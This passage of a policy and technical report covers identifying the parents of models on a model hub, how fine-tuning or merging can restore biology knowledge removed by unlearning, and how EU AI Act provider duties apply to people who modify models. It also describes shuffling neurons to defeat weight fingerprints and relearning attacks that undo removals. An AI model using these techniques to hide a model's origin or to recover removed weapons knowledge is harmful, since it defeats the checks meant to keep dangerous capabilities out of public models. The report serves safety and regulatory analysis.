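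One of the new rules could misidentify the parent of a model fine-tuned from an unlearned one. Many variants trained from the same model can be closer to each other than to their parent, so the method picks the oldest of a model's nearest relatives as the parent. A fine-tune of U has both U and B among its near relatives, and because B is older, the rule might attach the fine-tune to B. The map would then show the right family but could be wrong about whether the removal was ever applied.

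### How modelDNA reaches a verdict

In July 2026, two independent authors, Bin Adil and Aamir, released modelDNA, a tool anyone can run on a laptop. It compares a suspect model with a reference collection of 37 foundation models in five steps.

1. It reads the start of the suspect's weight file, which lists every matrix with its name, size and position.
2. It reads 32 short runs of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. A fixed rule chooses the positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so two models of the same shape are sampled in exactly the same places. For a model with 7 billion weights this means downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.
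3. It computes four signals for the suspect and each candidate parent. The first is how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer. The second compares small vectors that rescale or shift the activations, and the third is the cosine between the two models' sampled weights. The fourth compares the largest singular values of selected matrices, numbers that describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input and that stay the same if somebody reorders its rows.
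4. It combines the four signals, x₁ to x₄, into a probability.
5. It assigns one of eight verdicts, including exact copy, quantised copy, fine-tune, likely merge, no match and insufficient evidence.

The formula in the fourth step is an ordinary logistic model:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄)))

The coefficients b₁ to b₄ can't be negative, so greater similarity never counts as evidence against descent. If the tool can't compute a signal, it uses the average value for unrelated models, so missing data doesn't look like a match.

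The tool names a parent only if p is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it abstains and reports that the models may belong to the same family. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold this high because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative.

They call the probability calibrated, which would mean that verdicts with p = 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. But they fitted the coefficients on artificial models they had generated, and they advise readers to trust the ranking of candidates more than the exact probabilities.

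### How good the test was

For the main test, the researchers picked 15 real models, each with its parents documented by its publisher. This documentation is a better standard than the hub's metadata, which the tool is meant to check. They set two models aside because they expected the tool to abstain on them, and compared the other 13 with eight candidate parents.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| True parent ranked first | 13 of 13 |
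| Unrelated pairs wrongly reported as related | 0 of 107 |
| Lowest probability for a true parent | 0.94 |
| Highest probability for an unrelated pair | 0.66 |

The 107 unrelated pairs were hard ones, such as a model paired with a wrong parent from another family. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no result fell into the abstention band, but the unrelated pair at 0.66 is inside it. The tool would have labelled that pair possibly related, a milder error than a false accusation.

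The test is small, as they acknowledge. With 13 successes in 13 attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as about 79% at the 95% confidence level. With no errors in 107 pairs, the true error rate could be almost 3%, or somewhat higher because many pairs share a model. Even one error per thousand comparisons would matter on a hub of this size, because checking a million unrelated models against a single base would produce about a thousand false matches.

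The tool was better at finding a model's parent than at identifying how the model was derived from it. It classed one light fine-tune of Llama 2 as a quantised copy because its sampled weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the parent's. It also has difficulty telling copies at 4 bits or below from light fine-tunes, since rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. The tool was meant to abstain on two models. For one, a copy in a packed 4-bit format, it ranked the true parent first but did not name it as the parent. For the other, SOLAR, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, it returned "no match" and reported the difference in layers.

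Checking whether a removal applies to a model is harder than any task in this test, because the user needs to tell B and U apart. The reference collection holds foundation models, so a fine-tune of U would probably be identified as a fine-tune of B. If somebody added U to the collection, B and U would probably both score close to 1. The tool treats two candidates from the same family as a tie when their probabilities are within 0.03 of each other, so it would rightly not choose between them.

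### Reading the recipe of a merge

Bin Adil and Aamir's second tool may do better here. It estimates how much each parent contributed to a merge, using only the sampled weights. Call the merge's samples y and the candidates' samples x₀ to xₙ. The tool looks for the proportions α₀ to αₙ that minimise

‖y − (α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ)‖²

under the condition that they add up to 1.

Without the condition, the answer would be close to noise. The parents of a merge are usually fine-tunes of one base and have nearly identical weights, so many different mixtures fit almost equally well. But if the proportions must add up to 1, then α₀ is 1 minus the rest, and the problem becomes

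y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + … + αₙ(xₙ − x₀)

When x₀ is the common base, the differences on the right are the parents' task vectors. Fine-tunes made for different purposes change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so their contributions are easy to separate.

Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on merges whose makers had published the recipe. In NeuralPipe, a SLERP merge, the proportions vary from layer to layer. The estimates for the attention matrices, which form one of the two main parts of each layer, had a correlation of 0.999 with the published proportions. For Monarch, made from three parents with DARE and TIES, the published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

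The tool still did not certify Monarch as a merge. It certifies a merge only if the mixture fits better than the best single parent by at least 0.30, on a scale where an exact merge scores near 1. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 0.25 by chance, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little. Monarch scored only 0.219, because DARE's random deletions had added noise and two of Monarch's parents were very similar.

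In the running example, the calculation should give half U, half F and none of B for the average of U and F. Since F is known to descend from B, the result would also show that half of the unlearning update is left. The same calculation could help to show whether a simple fine-tune came from B or U. With those as the only candidates, a proportion near 1 for U would suggest U, and a proportion near 0 would suggest B. Looking at each layer separately would be sensible, because Li and colleagues' unlearning method changes only three layers. Bin Adil and Aamir did not test unlearned models, so this use remains a proposal.

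The answer also depends on which candidates the user lists. If they list B and F but leave out U, the best fit for the merge is roughly half B and half F, and those proportions give no sign of a removal. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of a model called AlphaMonarch, the tool assigned 44% to a grandparent, although it correctly did not classify the result as a merge. When they included the true parent, the tool assigned it 100%.

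### Attestation with the owner's help

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for formal disputes, in which the owner of the supposed parent model gives evidence to a trusted authority. The paper argues that similar weights alone are too easy to fake or disguise, and that a test should also check whether the two models' knowledge differs as their weights would predict.

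Let θ_P be the weights of the supposed parent, θ_C those of the supposed child, and θ₀ the parent's weights at the start of its training. The authority builds a third model:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + (θ_P − θ_C)

The difference in brackets contains what fine-tuning changed, with the sign reversed. It isn't a working model by itself, so Shang and colleagues add it to the starting weights. The authority then gives all three models the same probe inputs, converts their responses into vectors, and checks whether

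K(P) ≈ K(C) + K(Δ)

K stands for a model's responses on subjects the parent had learned. The parent's knowledge should equal what the child kept plus what it lost or altered.

Shang and colleagues describe this consistency as a necessary condition for descent, so a model that fails the test is not a fine-tune of the supposed parent. Passing can't prove descent without a well-chosen threshold. They report reliable results for image classifiers, image generators and language models, including stolen models that had been pruned or fine-tuned several times.

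Shang and colleagues also consider false claims of parentage, where someone presents a close relative of the true parent, such as a grandparent, as the parent to take credit for a popular model. This is much like telling B from U, which modelDNA would probably leave as a tie. But the authority needs the full weights of both models, the starting weights, and a set of probe inputs, whereas modelDNA needs only a published file. Shang and colleagues assume that model platforms keep the parent's evidence safe from tampering, but Hugging Face's documentation of model cards has no field for that evidence.

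The attestation method suits a developer who already suspects a particular model and can get a court to order disclosure, but it isn't practical for a hobbyist choosing between two programming models.

### What comparisons of weights miss

Distillation means training a new model to imitate another model's answers. The new model has its own weights, so comparing weights can't connect it to its teacher. If somebody distilled B and the student learned the virology, modelDNA should return no match. The student isn't a derivative in the sense used here, because it wasn't made from B's weights, but its dangerous knowledge still came from B. Tests that compare the models' answers or activations might reveal the connection, but they require running both models.

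People can also hide a relationship on purpose. The order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary, so if somebody shuffles them and shuffles the next layer to match, the model gives the same answers. But its weights no longer line up with the parent's, and modelDNA's first three signals can fail. The singular values, which are the fourth signal, don't change, so a model that matches only on the fourth is suspicious. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have beaten fingerprints that people had thought robust, and that their tool offers no protection against somebody who can afford extensive retraining. "No match" is therefore weak evidence that a model is independent, especially since SOLAR got the same result without anyone trying to hide its origin.

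An accusation based on a model's weights can be hard to settle. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a measure of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the same measure in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's model. Huawei denied it, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet before a neutral party could repeat it. For days people argued about the number without knowing that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore publish the typical scores of unrelated models with every result, and word their verdicts as "statistically consistent with derivation". Their tool reports a contradiction only if the uploader named a parent and the weights clearly indicate a different origin, not if the uploader left the field empty.

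Where removed knowledge is concerned, a false match with B could make a hospital lose its reputation for having chosen a safer model. People could also blame U's developer for an unrelated model that was falsely matched with U.

### From the parent to the claim

Knowing a model's parent helps predict what it can do. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the scores of 2,934 Hugging Face models on six standard benchmarks. Including family relationships raised the correlation between predicted and true scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. Their simplest method predicts a new model's result on each question by averaging the results of its close relatives.

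That method could be badly wrong for removed knowledge, because fine-tuning can undo a removal even though it mostly preserves the abilities that standard benchmarks measure. Using the parent alone, the method would predict a biology score of 32% for every fine-tune of Wang and colleagues' unlearned Zephyr-7B, but the fine-tunes on unrelated data averaged 58%.

Suppose a tester finds a programming model on the hub that scores 60% on the WMDP biology questions. If the model descends from B, no removal claim applied to it, and the score is expected. If it descends from U, the score refutes U's removal claim only if that claim covers this kind and amount of fine-tuning, so the tester should check what the claim covers.

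A tester who knows a derivative's lineage but has no score for it still has to run the questions on it. If the derivative descends from U, somebody once tried to remove the biology knowledge, but fine-tuning may have undone the removal. If it descends from B, it probably still has the knowledge, though somebody may have removed it later without saying so.

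## When a downstream modifier becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

Suppose a tester traces a derivative to U and finds that the derivative has regained the biology knowledge. Under the EU AI Act, the person who made the derivative has duties for it as a model only if they count as its provider. Most people who fine-tune, adapt or quantise a model don't, because the European Commission bases provider status mainly on the amount of computation used, and its threshold is far above what they use.

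### Who counts as a provider

Article 3(3) of the Act defines the provider of a general-purpose AI model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether for payment or free of charge. Article 3 also defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists software libraries, direct downloads, physical copies and APIs (which let programs use a model on someone else's server) as ways to place a model on the market.

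The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these definitions. If somebody develops a model and uploads it to a hub, that person is the provider, not the hub, wherever they live. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that marks the amendments of July 2026, shows that the Act still covers providers outside the EU who place models on the EU market.

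The words "commercial activity" matter most to hobbyists. A free model can still fall under the Act, since a company may publish a free fine-tune to attract customers for its paid services. But the person who trained the Victorian adapter for fun, and has no business connected with it, has a good argument that they never placed it on the market. The Commission refers to the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, for details and says each case needs its own assessment.

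Two other exclusions, both reproduced in ETO Agora, a collection of AI laws, are narrower than they seem. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, so it stops applying once the model is released commercially. Article 2(10) exempts private, non-professional use, but only for deployers, the people who use AI systems. Someone who publishes a model has to rely on the definition of "making available" instead.

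The European Commission also counts a model as placed on the market when somebody uses it in internal processes that are essential for serving third parties or that affect people's rights. A fine-tune that drafts the hospital's discharge letters could therefore qualify, even if it never leaves the building and nobody outside can download it.

A company can even become the provider of a model it hasn't changed. If U's developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU, but a company obtains U elsewhere and sells a product in the EU that contains U, the Commission treats that company as U's provider.

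### The significant-change test

Recital 97 mentions models "modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act sets no condition for when the person who modifies a model becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission supplies a condition for downstream modifiers, meaning actors other than the original provider who aren't acting on that provider's behalf. When it is unclear who made the modification, as with fine-tuning through an API, control of the weights may be an important factor. People who download an open-weight model control their own copy, so there is rarely any doubt that they, not the original developer, modified it.

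A downstream modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk here means large-scale risk, for instance to public health or security, that is specific to capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

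The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

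The word "indicative" leaves open the possibility that a smaller modification also changes a model significantly. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission states the rule much more firmly, writing that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The Stack's news report *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* states the rule just as firmly.

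Lawyers mostly follow the guidelines rather than the shorter FAQ. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the one-third criterion a "rule of thumb" and treats the significance of the change as the real test, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute isn't the only thing that could trigger provider status. This reading seems right, since a short FAQ can't sensibly narrow the document it summarises. Neither text is binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

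Anyone who cites the guidelines should check which version they have, because the paragraph numbers may differ. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025 as the annex to C(2025) 5045 final, a document approving the content of a draft. In that text, paragraphs 60 to 71 contain the rules on modifiers. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a page from the University of Trento, dates their enactment to November 2025 and describes the same test, criterion and replacement values. Several cross-references in the July text place the one-third criterion in paragraph 60, although it appears in paragraph 63.

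Orrick reads the Blue Guide to mean that a licensee also becomes a provider by placing a modified model on the market under its own name or trademark, however small the change. This fits the wording of Article 3(3) but is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that modifiers become providers "only if" the change is significant. Practically every derivative on a hub appears under its uploader's account name. If that were enough, most businesses that publish a fine-tune would be providers, yet the Commission's FAQ says it wants to spare the vast majority of developers. Still, a company that sells a lightly modified model under its own brand can't be certain that a court would side with the Commission.

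### The one-third line in numbers

For large language models that use all their weights on every token, the European Commission accepts a standard approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Suppose B has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Unlearning took so little compute that U has practically the same total training compute as B. The hospital then fine-tunes all of U's weights on 10 million tokens of clinical notes.

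Original training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

One third of that: 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The hospital's fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

The hospital's fine-tuning is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000. When a modifier fine-tunes all the weights, P is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the criterion only compares token counts. To meet it, the hospital would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what B's developer used and more text than any hospital has in its clinical notes.

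The Commission doesn't discuss adapters. Training one still means running every text through all 8 billion weights, but it skips the updates for the frozen ones, so it takes roughly 4 · P · D FLOP, or 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP on 10 million tokens. Counting only the adapter's few million weights would give a far smaller number, but the hobbyist is well below the threshold either way. The person who converts U to 4 bits does no training.

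The threshold changes when the original developer doesn't disclose enough for anyone to estimate the original model's training compute. The table shows how many tokens of full fine-tuning would put a modifier over the threshold. All three original models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, but the last column assumes the modifier can't know that.

| Size of the original model | Original training compute | Tokens to cross, compute known | Tokens to cross, compute unknown |
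|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 trillion | 690 billion |
| 70 billion weights | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 trillion | 79 billion |
| 400 billion weights (systemic risk) | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 trillion | 1.4 trillion |

A developer's secrecy therefore lowers the threshold at which modifiers become providers, by a factor of 63 for the model with 70 billion weights. It also makes the threshold uneven across model sizes. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat models of all sizes equally, since running the same amount of data through a larger model takes more compute. With the fixed replacement value, modifiers of the 70-billion model reach the threshold with less than an eighth as much data as modifiers of the 8-billion one.

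The guidelines also use "training compute" in two senses. For models without systemic risk, it means compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. For models with systemic risk, it is cumulative and includes other work that improved the model, such as generating training text that isn't publicly available. If somebody has a model write a hundred practice problems and keeps the best ten, the compute for all hundred counts. A well-funded company that builds on a very large model could therefore be closer to the threshold than it would calculate using 6 · P · D.

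Some models in this field fall outside these rules. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the compute at which the Commission normally starts to regard a model as general-purpose. Unless these models or small fine-tunes of them showed unusual breadth, no one would count as their provider under this part of the Act.

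### Counting the compute behind a merge

Merging U with the programming model F can take a few minutes on an ordinary computer, but training the two models took far more compute. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission counts the compute used to train merged or averaged weights toward the new model's cumulative training compute, which helps determine whether that model has systemic risk. The Commission doesn't say whether the same compute also counts as having been "used for the modification", which determines whether the person who merged the models becomes a provider.

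Suppose F's maker used 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP to fine-tune B on 10 billion tokens of code. If we treat U as the original model, the threshold is still 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

| What counts as modification compute | Amount | Compared with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Only training done by the person who merges | None | Below |
| All the training behind F | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Three times above |
| Only the training that F had after B | 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP | 500 times below |

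The first reading is the most natural, because averaging two weight files uses no training compute. It also means that nobody can cross the compute threshold by merging, however much the result differs from either parent.

On the second reading, almost anyone who merges two models of similar size and publishes the result commercially becomes a provider, because training the second parent always took far more than a third of the compute used to train the first. Someone who briefly ran a merging script would exceed the threshold, while the hospital could train for weeks and stay half a million times below it. The Commission can't intend this, since it expects few current modifications to meet the criterion.

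The second reading also counts the same training twice. Most of the compute behind F is the original training of B, which U already includes. Adding both parents' totals gives 14.4 × 10^23 FLOP for a merge whose weights took only slightly more than 7.2 × 10^23 to produce. The error grows with the number of models merged, and it can change how the merge is classified. Fourteen fine-tunes of B, each counted in full, come to about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just enough for the Act to presume that a merge that averages them is among the most advanced models. Hobbyists often merge a dozen small fine-tunes, and the results are clearly not frontier models. A provider could contest the presumption, but would first have to notify the Commission.

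Counting each training run once avoids both problems. It is compatible with the annex, where the Commission calls for including the compute used to train the combined weights but doesn't say to add it up separately for every parent. It also fits the Commission's reasons for the threshold, since the Commission assumes that a modifier who crosses it has added a large amount of new data. A merge of U with F adds 10 billion new tokens. If F's maker had instead trained B on 6 trillion tokens of code, merging F with U would add compute equal to more than a third of the original, and it would be reasonable to ask somebody to document the result.

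But counting each run once requires knowing that U and F share a base, and the uploader of F may not have named it. Someone who can't identify F's base can't tell which of the three amounts to report. When the merge treats both parents alike, it is also unclear which one is the original. This hardly affects the arithmetic when both are fine-tunes of B, but it matters a good deal when the test concerns capabilities, because U lacks the biology knowledge and F has it.

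For now, a person who merges existing models without training anything has a strong argument that they fall below the compute threshold for becoming a provider. None of the three ways of counting compute reflects whether the merge restored the removed knowledge. Averaging the models' weights takes the same compute whether it restores all of the removed biology knowledge or none of it.

### Knowledge that returns below the line

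The one-third compute criterion is only indicative, so restoring knowledge might count as a significant change in capabilities however little compute it took. In DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the firm's lawyers report seeing institutions fine-tune open-weight models on fairly small datasets and quickly change what the models can do, using far less than a third of the original compute. They conclude that a modifier could make a significant change well before reaching that threshold.

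The relearning experiments are an extreme case of this, because a few hundred training steps or fewer restored most of what unlearning had suppressed. If U scored 29% on the WMDP biology questions and a derivative of U scores 60%, the derivative has gained an ability that U's developer thought dangerous enough to remove. A business deciding whether to build a product on the derivative would want to know that.

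There are also good arguments against treating the hospital as a provider. The change affects one narrow subject, and the model is otherwise as capable as before. Whether anything changed also depends on the comparison, since a merge of U and F has biology knowledge that U lacks but F already had. The European Commission's guidelines also quote the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes "aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type". The hospital wanted better clinical notes, not knowledge of weapons biology. However, the Commission's own test concerns what a modification leads to and doesn't mention its aim.

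A better argument for the hospital comes from the Commission's reason for transferring duties to people who modify models with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the risk changes after a modification large enough to reach the one-third threshold. But a developer who releases an unlearned model can easily foresee that ordinary fine-tuning may undo the removal, because researchers have shown this repeatedly. That makes it harder to justify shifting responsibility for the result to whoever did the fine-tuning.

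The systemic-risk part of the test is of little use for a model the size of U. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model with 8 billion parameters that regains its knowledge of pathogens may become more dangerous without posing systemic risk in the legal sense.

If the original model is much larger, it may matter how the developer removed the knowledge. To show that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, a developer may cite its test results and how they curated its training data. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, and treats such a model as having systemic risk regardless. Data filtering looks more like evidence of what the model can do, while unlearning looks more like a safeguard, especially since the knowledge often remains in the model. One could then argue that undoing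 the unlearning doesn't change the model's systemic risk, because the Commission never counted the unlearning as lowering it. That conclusion would be odd, since the change makes the model more useful to a terrorist, and the Commission could answer that the test concerns the actual change in risk, not the model's classification.

The case for provider status seems strongest against a company that deliberately retrains a very large model to restore weapons knowledge and then sells the result, and it is weakest against the hospital. A court could decide either case differently, but anyone who relies on the Commission's published position can expect the Commission not to act against small modifications.

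The Commission had reasons to judge modifications by compute, which is easy to estimate before the work starts. A capability test would require every small company to evaluate its fine-tune before it knew whether the rules applied. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities when explaining its threshold for general-purpose models. It describes the one-third criterion for modifications as primarily forward-looking, since the compute spent on them may grow, and says it may change its approach as technology and the market develop. This is a sensible compromise for most purposes, but growth in compute won't make the criterion any better at detecting restored knowledge, because restoring knowledge takes very little compute.

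The criterion is also easy to avoid through a series of smaller modifications. Orrick points out that the Commission doesn't say whether one modifier's successive changes add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. On a hub, the changes usually come from different people. If ten people modify B one after another, each using 5% of its original compute, the last model has had additional training equal to half of that compute, yet each person is far below the one-third threshold. Each person's share would be smaller still if measured against the total compute of the model they downloaded, which includes the earlier modifications.

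A business whose modifications stay below the threshold remains responsible for any product it builds, but according to CMS it takes on no duties as a provider of the model. CMS advises such businesses to record why their modifications don't count as significant. For a derivative of U, that record should include WMDP scores from before and after the modification. Otherwise, the business would be claiming that the model's capabilities hadn't changed significantly without having tested the one capability its supplier had warned about.

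### What a modifier owes after crossing the line

When a modifier becomes a provider, Recital 109 limits their obligations to the modification. The European Commission applies this limit to each of the four main duties in Article 53. The modifier must write technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model, both covering only what changed. They also need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training content, both covering only the data they added. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

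Open licences reduce the provider's duties further. The provider doesn't have to write documentation or appoint a representative if anyone may freely use, change and share the model, the provider doesn't make money from access to it, and the weights and basic information about the model are public.

| Modified model | Documentation | Copyright policy and training summary | EU representative, if based elsewhere | Risk duties |
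|---|---|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk, qualifying open licence | No | For the added data | No | No |
| No systemic risk, any other release | For the modification | For the added data | Yes | No |
| Original has systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these duties expressly requires a modifier to check whether an earlier removal still holds. The information for companies that build on the model is meant to help them understand its capabilities and limitations, so a modifier who knows that the removed biology knowledge has returned should say so there. To qualify for the exemption, even a provider with an open licence must publish some information about capabilities and limitations. But a modifier who never tested whether the knowledge had returned can truthfully describe the new training data without mentioning the removal.

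The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including with adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The evaluation could reveal restored weapons knowledge. But the requirement normally applies only to a company that has used more than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that was already among the largest, and such a company would probably test for dangerous knowledge anyway.

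Modifiers also get less time than original developers. Providers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DLA Piper reads the rules as not giving this extra time to anyone who significantly changes one of these older models, because that person is the provider of a new model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, but suggests that the Commission avoided expressly calling the modified model new.

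### High-risk systems and Article 25

Article 25, which is easily confused with the separate test for models, sets out when someone becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system. An AI system is a finished application, such as a program that helps select job candidates. A distributor, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's obligations if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Recital 84, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the background.

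Compute does not determine who counts as the provider of a high-risk system. A company could become one without training anything, by presenting a general chatbot built on U to employers as a tool for ranking applicants, and it would have no obligations as a provider of the model. Somebody who retrained U on 6 trillion tokens could become the provider of a model without building a system.

If the hospital builds its own application around its fine-tune, it may be the provider of that system under the ordinary definition, even if Article 25 doesn't apply. Whether the system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A system that drafts letters and one that decides which emergency patients to treat first can therefore be classified differently, even if their weights are identical. The return of weapons knowledge doesn't make the letter-writing system high-risk, but it could be relevant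 to the safety of a system that is high-risk for other reasons.

### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act. It came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, lists eleven changes. The main ones add two prohibited practices and postpone the obligations for high-risk systems, by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The guide states that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. That would leave the duties of model providers intact, because they have applied since August 2025. The postponement does affect someone who becomes a provider through Article 25, because most of the obligations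 they would take over now start later.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for model providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early October 2026 it did not appear to have published any decision that treated a downstream modifier as a provider, so how the rules apply to merges and restored knowledge remains untested.

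Companies that build products on other people's models can now complain as well. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened shortly before the enforcement powers began. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that it is one of three such routes and that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, keeps case files for ten years after closing them. The channel covers breaches by providers of general-purpose models. If a company builds a product on the merge of U and F and then finds that the merge contains the biology knowledge, it can use the channel against the person who made the merge only if that person counts as a provider.

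## What the original developer, the hub and the user still owe

Few of the people who build on U will count as providers of a model, but U's developer is still its provider and keeps whatever duties the AI Act attaches to U. The hub has its own rules about what it hosts, data protection law covers anyone who handles personal data, and a licence can bind the people who accept it, but none of these rules were written with removal claims in mind.

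### The documents that an open model can skip

The natural place for a removal claim is the documentation that Article 53(1) of the AI Act requires. Point (a) requires a technical file for the authorities, which includes the results of the provider's tests. Point (b) requires information for companies that build on the model. The European Commission says in its FAQ that this information should cover the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it, so a developer who had filtered out virology papers would have to describe the filtering. Providers must keep both documents up to date, so a developer who found out that a removal had failed would have to correct them.

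U's developer can skip both documents if U qualifies for the exemption for openly licensed models. The European Commission repeats the Act's reasoning that such models are already transparent. That reasoning applies less well to removals than to most things, because anyone can test public weights but nobody can tell from them what the developer tried to remove or which test the developer used.

Even an exempt model needs information on its capabilities and limitations, and a conscientious developer would describe the removal there. The developer could instead write that the model "may perform poorly on some scientific topics", but that would be of almost no use to the hospital, even though it is true.

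The copyright policy and the public summary of training content remain compulsory, because open weights don't reveal what a model learned from. The summary is a poor substitute for a removal claim because it describes what went into the training, leaving readers to guess what the developer left out. It could even mislead readers about an unlearned model. B learned from the hazardous papers, and the developer then used similar papers as the forget set. An accurate summary for U might list all these papers without showing that the second set was meant to remove what B had learned from the first.

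The Commission says that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn anything where this is impossible for past actions, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such cases in the copyright policy and the training summary.

### What the Code of Practice adds for the largest models

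At 8 billion weights, U is far too small for the systemic-risk rules. If B and U were among the most advanced models, an open licence would not exempt the developer from any duties, and the heavier duties in Article 55 would also apply.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of systemic-risk models, although others may sign it.

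Under the chapter, a provider's safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and fine-tuning attacks are one of the two examples of such pressure. The provider must also take account of how it releases the model, which sets a higher standard for open weights because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them. The list of possible measures starts with filtering the training data. It doesn't name unlearning, but it is open-ended. It would be hard for a provider to call RMU alone robust, since a little ordinary fine-tuning reversed most of an RMU removal in the experiments.

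The more a provider relies on a removal, the more testing the removal needs. If the provider considers U safe to publish only because the biology knowledge has been removed, it must test the removal thoroughly, with at least the skill of a likely attacker. OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss is this kind of test. If the provider has good evidence that even B would be safe, it can test the removal less.

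The provider must also take B into account when it assesses U. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. B and U are therefore legally two versions of one model. Samwald and colleagues likewise include versions with few or no safety measures when they define the model whose risk a provider must assess. If B is still available for download, U's low WMDP score is weak evidence about the risk of the model as a whole.

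A provider can take most measures only before release. It can give access to vetted users first and hold back the weights until it has seen how they use the model. If the risk later proves unacceptable, the code's options include changing the licence and withdrawing or recalling the model, but a recall can't remove copies people have already downloaded. The duty to protect the weights against theft ends once they are public.

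Suggested methods for monitoring after release include watching software repositories and public forums, paying people who find faults, and supporting outside research. A provider could reasonably add regular WMDP tests of U's most popular derivatives on the hub, but the code doesn't specifically require them. Samwald and colleagues define monitoring as lasting until the model is retired from the market. A provider that withdrew U after a failed removal could therefore argue that its duty to monitor had ended, even though people would still need to know which derivatives were affected.

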